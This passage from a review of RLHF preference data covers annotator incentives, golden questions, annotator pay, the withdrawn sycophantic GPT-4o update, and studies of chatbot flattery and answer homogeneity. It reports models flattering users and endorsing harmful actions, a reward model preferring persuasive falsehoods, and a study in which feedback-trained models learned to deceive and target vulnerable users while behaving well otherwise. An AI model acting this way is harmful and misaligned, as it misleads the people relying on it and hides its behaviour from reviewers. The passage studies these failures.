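Here $E'(\eta^*)$ is the marginal cost of effort at the target level, \$36 per unit of $\eta$ in this example, and $c$ is how strongly the check responds to effort. For repeated pairs, $c=1-\delta=0.9$, so $b$ is \$80. A base of \$23.80 then makes the job just worth taking.

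| Share judged carefully | Consistent labels | Average pay | Cost of effort | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | \$63.80 | \$0 | \$63.80 |
| 50% | 72.5% | \$81.80 | \$5.00 | \$76.80 |
| 90% | 90.5% | \$96.20 | \$16.20 | \$80.00 |
| 100% | 95% | \$99.80 | \$20.00 | \$79.80 |

The annotator does best at 90%, even though the company never observes effort. The same contract fails when the check is weak. If an expert checks pairs that split people 60 to 40, $c$ is only 0.04, so $b$ rises to \$1,800. The base then falls to about −\$836, which means the annotator would have to pay the company before starting work.

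Most people also dislike uncertain wages, and luck affects how many repeated pairs an annotator labels consistently, so the company has to pay extra to compensate for the risk. More checks reduce the role of luck. With $n$ checks, the company's loss compared with observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily with consistency, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ if the company pays an all-or-nothing bonus for reaching a pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by about 75% with steadily rising pay and 56% with the bonus.

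The bonus does worse because annotators adapt to it. As the test becomes more accurate, annotators well above the pass mark can put in less effort and still be nearly certain of the bonus. Their performance therefore falls towards the mark, where luck again affects whether they pass.

### Hidden test questions

A company can also hide comparisons with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. Suppose it includes 20 and pays a bonus for getting at least 16 right. If careful answers are always right and the rest are coin flips, an annotator who is careful on 90% of items earns the bonus 99.7% of the time. The chance falls to 41% for an annotator who is careful on half of the items, and to 0.6% for one who flips a coin on all of them.

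Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, derive two rules for choosing the questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answers must be certain, because a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness if careful people disagree on the question. The questions must also look like all the others, or annotators can concentrate on them and skim the rest. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, since annotators can game a small set more easily.

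To find such questions, they score every pair with a reward model and select the pairs it is most certain about. They suggest that experts make the final selection. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

Expert involvement is important because a reward model can be confident and wrong. Claude 2's reward model usually scored a persuasive falsehood above a denial with no explanation, and a golden question based on such a mistake would cost careful annotators their bonus. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) instead used questions on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Either way, golden questions test effort on easy comparisons, so they give little information about how annotators handle hard ones.

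Liu and colleagues tested the method with 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were test ("golden") questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both test questions right. For half of the participants, the test questions looked like ordinary ones. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence that identified each as a test and gave the answer to select. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

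| Type of test question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, with a gap of 11.1 percentage points instead of 7.0, but with only 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that golden questions can help identify careful annotators, but because everyone was eligible for a bonus, it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

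When no question has a certain answer, a company can use peer prediction, which pays each annotator according to how their answers compare with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this as an option for RLHF. None of these contracts suits ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes golden questions (ones with known answers) as infeasible for them too.

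### Annotators who try to steer the model

Annotators who work carefully can still answer dishonestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences once they understand how the company combines them.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, where Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warnings. Answer A is fairly short and has some warnings, while answer B is shorter and has none. The company picks the answer with the higher total value.

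| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value Ana reports if she pretends to dislike warnings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ana's false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Ana doesn't care about warnings, but by pretending to dislike them she gets B instead of A and gains 0.25, while Ben loses 0.50. Annotators normally report choices, not values, but Ana can have the same effect by rejecting answers that contain warnings. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single annotator who does this can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

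Under standard RLHF with anonymous annotators, people also gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves. For example, someone whose mild preference for an answer would lead them to choose it 60% of the time has more influence if they choose it every time.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up delivering only $1/k$ of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

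Suppose one voter values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while nine other people value A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that follows only the first voter's preference selects A, for a total value of 1, although B would give 9.99.

These are worst cases, and the researchers show that a company can do much better under extra assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. If three annotators weight warnings at 0, 0.5 and 1, both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the first annotator reports −10 instead, the mean falls to about −2.8, but the median stays at 0.5.

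Under this method, annotators gain almost nothing by misreporting their preferences if there are enough comparisons. If there are also enough annotators, the result approaches the best one for the group. The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, which may not hold for real text. Because the method uses a median, it also ignores how strongly annotators feel. If two annotators don't care about warnings and the third badly needs them, the median weight on warnings is zero.

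*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead proposes adjusting annotators' weights over time so that truthful feedback earns more influence or pay. All of these results concern what annotators could gain by misreporting, and none of them measure how often it happens. The temptation to misreport is probably greater for people who care about a particular model's politics than for contractors judging answers for a client they cannot identify.

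### Pay, time and training in practice

The best-documented complaints about time limits come from the Communications Workers of America, a trade union. For its *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was \$15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Counting three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the median wage to about \$13.60 an hour.

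Many of these workers receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey covers several kinds of data work, including rating search results, and records workers' opinions of their accuracy, not measured errors. A union that campaigns on these conditions may also attract dissatisfied respondents.

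The companies describe their practices more favourably. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human comparisons from NVIDIA, reports that the supplier Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, lists it openly and has specialists review disputes. Another supplier, Translated, limits sign-ups so that annotators spend less unpaid time looking for work. The paper does not test whether annotators experience the suppliers' policies as described.

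*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, October 2026) describes a report that accuses Scale AI's platform Outlier of underpaying workers, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent. The policies in the NVIDIA paper predate this accusation and do not address tracking.

Annotators' pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily tally, found that on 4 December 2026 the highest-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised \$300 an hour to US residents, and the lowest-paying one \$24. People may earn less than these advertised rates once they count unpaid time. The high end reflects a shift towards hiring professionals to teach models to do the professionals' jobs, which The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls both a bonanza and bleak.

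Even well-paid work can be insecure. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that the data company Mercor required a writer to install monitoring software. Managers would not name the client, and they paused the project two days after the writer started, then cancelled it. This is one worker's account, but it shows that annotators may know little about what their judgements are for.

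Low pay does not always save money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The nominal cost was \$40.98 per 100 examples, but discarding the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers raised it to \$93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost \$68.75. They were also more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

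Developers don't always select annotators for accuracy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that for its early helpfulness and harmlessness data, Anthropic chose the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Choosing people by output can favour those who work fastest, though Anthropic's labels were not necessarily poor as a result.

### Stress and disturbing material

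Collecting harmlessness data requires people to read harmful text. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, describes workers annotating material to teach a system how to write autopsy reports. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites company teams that responded to concerns about such work by changing annotators' pay and offering mental health resources.

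Stress affects annotators' wellbeing, which matters in itself, but it might also change which answers they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain may favour answers that offer quick and intense emotional validation. If strain shifted many annotators' preferences in the same direction, averaging their judgements would not remove the bias, and agreement checks would miss it because the annotators would still agree with one another.

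Suppose annotators compare a validating answer with an equally good plain one, and calm annotators choose the validating answer 50% of the time while strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If strained annotators make 40% of the judgements, the validating answer wins 58% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score validating answers higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it. They found that most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate content or label it for safety, and less concerns people who rank chatbots' answers. Strain could still carry over if the same workers do both jobs.

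### Handing the work to a chatbot

An annotator can also save effort by asking a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had at least once seen answers they believed came from a chatbot. This figure doesn't show what share of answers were affected. Earlier studies they cite estimate that about a third of crowdworkers use chatbots for writing tasks.

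The researchers' evidence was often weak. The most common signs among the 44 were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste, but workers can get around these. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

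These figures apply most directly to the example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. Chatbot use may be harder to detect in comparisons, because a click leaves no writing style to examine. A capable chatbot would also pass the main checks, since it would usually answer golden questions correctly and could label repeated pairs consistently. The company would then be paying human wages for an AI judge without knowing its instructions or being able to correct its biases. Scale AI and Translated took measures to stop annotators from using chatbots for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but blocking chatbots on a work platform does not stop someone from using one on a phone.

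### From labels to trained models

There is fair evidence that working conditions and instructions can change labels. Hosking's annotators gave more weight to errors when they had searched for them first. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed some majority harm labels. There is little evidence that pay, time limits or monitoring change a trained model. Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge finished models, but did not vary the limit or train on those judgements.

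The closest evidence linking annotators' pay and deadlines to model quality is indirect. Liu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024), who found that summarising and dialogue models performed worse as the preference data became noisier. If low pay or short deadlines add noise, they should make models worse, but the size of the effect is unknown. Liu and colleagues also note that developers mix data from many annotators and often from AI judges, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a model's faults to one annotator's effort.

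There is stronger evidence that annotators' instructions affect models than that pay, time limits or monitoring do. OpenAI told annotators to reward humility, and InstructGPT hedged when asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin. Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more harmful reply, and its early models learned what to avoid but not how to respond well. Both companies suspected that the instructions contributed to these results, but neither tested this by training a second model on the same answers judged under different instructions.

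Researchers could test the effects of working conditions directly by adapting the experiment by Ali and colleagues. They would compare annotators working under different conditions, rather than annotators from different demographic groups. For example, they could compare flat pay with a bonus, or three minutes per comparison with ten. They would need to assign annotators to these conditions at random and have every group judge the same answers.

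## Chatbots in use: incidents, audits and user studies

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. People who study released chatbots usually have to guess how the developer trained them, but OpenAI described which training signals it had changed for this version.

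### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), in which it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o anew for each update, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked it. The April update combined changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), data freshness and the use of user feedback, among others. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which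 had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest shift in weights can do this because optimisation magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. At $\beta=10$, a model that initially gave both equally often would give the frank answer 98% of the time under the first weighting and 12% of the time under the second.

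OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new reward. The first account also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so the change in April was probably in how the data entered the reward.

The update passed through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Why the problem got through |
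|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Results looked good, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some found it slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Flattery needs no malicious user |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | These users seemed to like the model |

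The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them. Only the expert testers gave an independent warning, and OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded positively.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and give hands-on testing more weight. It would also let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the metrics were good. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in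 either account to stop training on their ratings.

### Users as a source of feedback

Unlike paid annotators, who usually judge answers to someone else's question and follow the developer's instructions, ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, without instructions. The advantages are that the questions are genuine and that users know better than any annotator what they needed. OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

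A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so it cannot show whether the user would have preferred a franker one. Rating is also usually optional, and the users who do it may not be typical. Suppose 10% of users love being flattered and click thumbs-up half the time, while the other 90% mildly dislike it and click thumbs-down 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 users who receive a flattering answer, 50 would click thumbs-up and 18 would click thumbs-down, even though 900 disliked the flattery.

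Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways to get it, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

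The reweighting formula makes this result less surprising, because training adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, and a conversation that reveals a vulnerable user is a different prompt from one that does not. Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that the incentive can produce such behaviour, but not how often real users' clicks would do so.

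### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by its visitors' votes. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to train models that please voters, even if they never use the votes as training data.

Voters seem to reward agreement. The Meta audit found that the more agreeable of two answers won 59% of the time, which would correspond to a lead of about 63 points over an otherwise equal rival on Chatbot Arena's chess-style rating scale. The real advantage of agreeableness is probably smaller, because the audit covers only conversations in which the user made a claim, and the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preference for agreement was stronger when users gave no sign of being open to disagreement.

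Votes may also reward persuasive style. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing. But the same reward improved accuracy when Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, so the votes evidently carry information about quality too.

A single ranking also hides differences among voters, such as the regional differences in PRISM. A developer could therefore climb a leaderboard by appealing to the people who vote there. These studies show that this is possible, but they contain no direct evidence that a particular developer has done it.

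### Advice from chatbots and from people

Sycophancy matters most when people act on what a chatbot tells them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal problems, where there is often no fact to check. They compared how often 11 models and human advice-givers endorsed what the user did or planned to do, using 3,027 requests. The human replies came from professional columnists and the highest-voted comments on Reddit.

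The main result of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, preprint 2025) is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Secondary accounts disagree about what this means, but the preprint's counts show that the difference is in percentage points. Among replies that took a side, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average and people did so 39% of the time. That is a gap of about 48 percentage points, and more than twice the human rate.

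These rates exclude most of the replies, because most neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly disapproved of it. The next table also shows selected results for all replies, based on the preprint's counts. The last column comes from a separate test on 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

| Source of reply | Endorsed, of replies taking a side | Endorsed, of all replies | Disapproved, of all replies | Harmful actions endorsed, of replies taking a side |
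|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 12% | 19% | not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 5% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 28% | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% | 2% | 71% |

Much of the gap arises because the models rarely criticize users. GPT-4o endorsed users in 19% of its replies, not far above the 12% for people, but it disapproved in only 2%, compared with 19% for people. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, endorsed users about as rarely as people did but also almost never disapproved. The human replies may be unusually blunt, since Reddit voters tend to see lively verdicts before cautious ones, but only a large bias would explain a difference of this size.

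In a third test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human figure for comparison is 0% only because the researchers chose the posts this way, and a second human panel would have sided with some of the posters.

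The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figures do not describe the chatbots of late 2026.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

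The table shows how ratings on scales from 1 to 7 differed between participants who received the supportive replies and the other participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

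Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones.

The participants also preferred the replies that took their side, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to want to use the model again after such replies. This supplies a step missing from OpenAI's account, because a developer that trains on thumbs-ups or measures success by return visits would reward these replies. The Meta audit found a much weaker preference for agreement in most annotation data, but its annotators mostly had nothing at stake, and the answers they compared seldom gave opposite judgments of the annotators' character.

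The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism. The whole difference between the groups may have come from participants becoming more willing to apologise when the model called their behaviour morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. The disputes in the live chat were deliberately ambiguous, so the critical model was not necessarily more accurate than the supportive one. The study recorded ratings and intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later mended a friendship.

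### Flattery from context

A chatbot can become more sycophantic without any change to its training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models, varying the text that came before the message. Adding the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

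An earlier conversation with the user also raised the rate, and so did a conversation with a different fictional user. The models were apparently responding to personal talk itself as well as to facts about the person they were answering. Long analytical text slightly lowered the rate, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

The profile's effect was more than twice the 2.95-point gap between opposite training rubrics in the same study. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that what a developer puts in a chatbot's memory can matter as much as the reward used in training. OpenAI had similarly noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

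The messages were designed to provoke the behavior being measured, so the increase could be smaller in ordinary conversations. The increase could also build up over many conversations, which a test with one message and one reply cannot detect.

### Different chatbots, similar answers

If millions of people consult chatbots that answer alike, variety could shrink across society even when each answer is good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests that people had sent to a real chatbot. For a closer look at 25 of the models, they collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1.

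Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but two answers to the same request can be expected to score higher because they share a topic and a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this with Jiang's data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang's data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with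 a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implies.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers of 43 models from the original study and found rivers in 90% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in about 3%. The answers are, if anything, more concentrated than two groups would suggest, though there is a long tail of rarer images. When they tested newer models on 12 topics, time was among the topics with the least varied answers.

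People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Without human answers for comparison, it is unclear whether the models give less varied answers than the people they might replace or have learned a common human habit.

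When the researchers reworded the request to ask for startling imagery or to tell the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. This partial improvement fits the results for verbalized sampling.

Jiang and colleagues also found a possible link with preference training. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less closely on answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model that scores equally good answers differently would train a chatbot to favour one of them for no good reason. Part of the drop in agreement is to be expected, however, because any two sets of scores correlate less once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are excluded.

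### Chatbots compared with web search

Similarity of meaning says little about how much information a reader could get. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims instead. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, split the replies into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity is

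$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. If a model makes four different claims about a topic but one of them accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, $D$ is about 2.6. Because a larger sample turns up more rare claims, the researchers trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of what its source would eventually produce.

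Every model's output was less diverse than the top 40 pages from a Google search on the same topic, and the method probably understates the diversity of search. Giving a model search results before it answered narrowed the gap, but the United States gained more than some other countries because the pages about it were more varied. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' own knowledge matched English-language Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

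Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. But diversity rose over the three years in most model families, with Qwen as the exception, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots inevitably become narrower with each generation. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the variety on the web may be error. The study also compares what the two sources could supply, which may differ from what a typical reader takes away, since few people read 40 pages on a topic.

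### Why finished products rarely reveal the cause

Someone outside the company can change what a chatbot reads but not how its developer trained it. The personalisation experiment is convincing about context because the researchers ran the same models with and without the profile. Outsiders cannot run an equivalent test of preference training on a finished product. Comparisons with Cheng's human advice-givers and Wright's web pages show how much chatbots differ from other sources, but those differences reflect everything that went into the chatbots, including the original training text and the developer's standing instructions as well as preference training.

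Comparing products has the same weakness. Chatbots from different companies may give similar answers because annotators everywhere like the same things, or because the models were trained on shared data or on text written by other models. Jiang and colleagues mention the last two as possible explanations but leave the cause open. Caution is reasonable because some models in the stage-by-stage experiments lost most of their variety during SFT, before any preference training.

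The GPT-4o version that Cheng and colleagues tested came from November 2024, and it endorsed users in 91% of the replies that took a side. The reward that OpenAI added in April 2025 cannot have caused that, so the withdrawn update strengthened an existing tendency. Earlier preference training may have produced the tendency, but so may the example answers used in SFT.

OpenAI had every version of the model, but the tests it reported do not fully separate the causes. Three changes, each either present or absent, make eight possible versions. OpenAI's account covers five of them: the old model, the released update, and three versions with one change each. OpenAI mentions no tests of the other three, which combine two changes at a time. Those tests could have shown whether the thumbs reward needed just one of the other changes, or both, to make the model flatter users.
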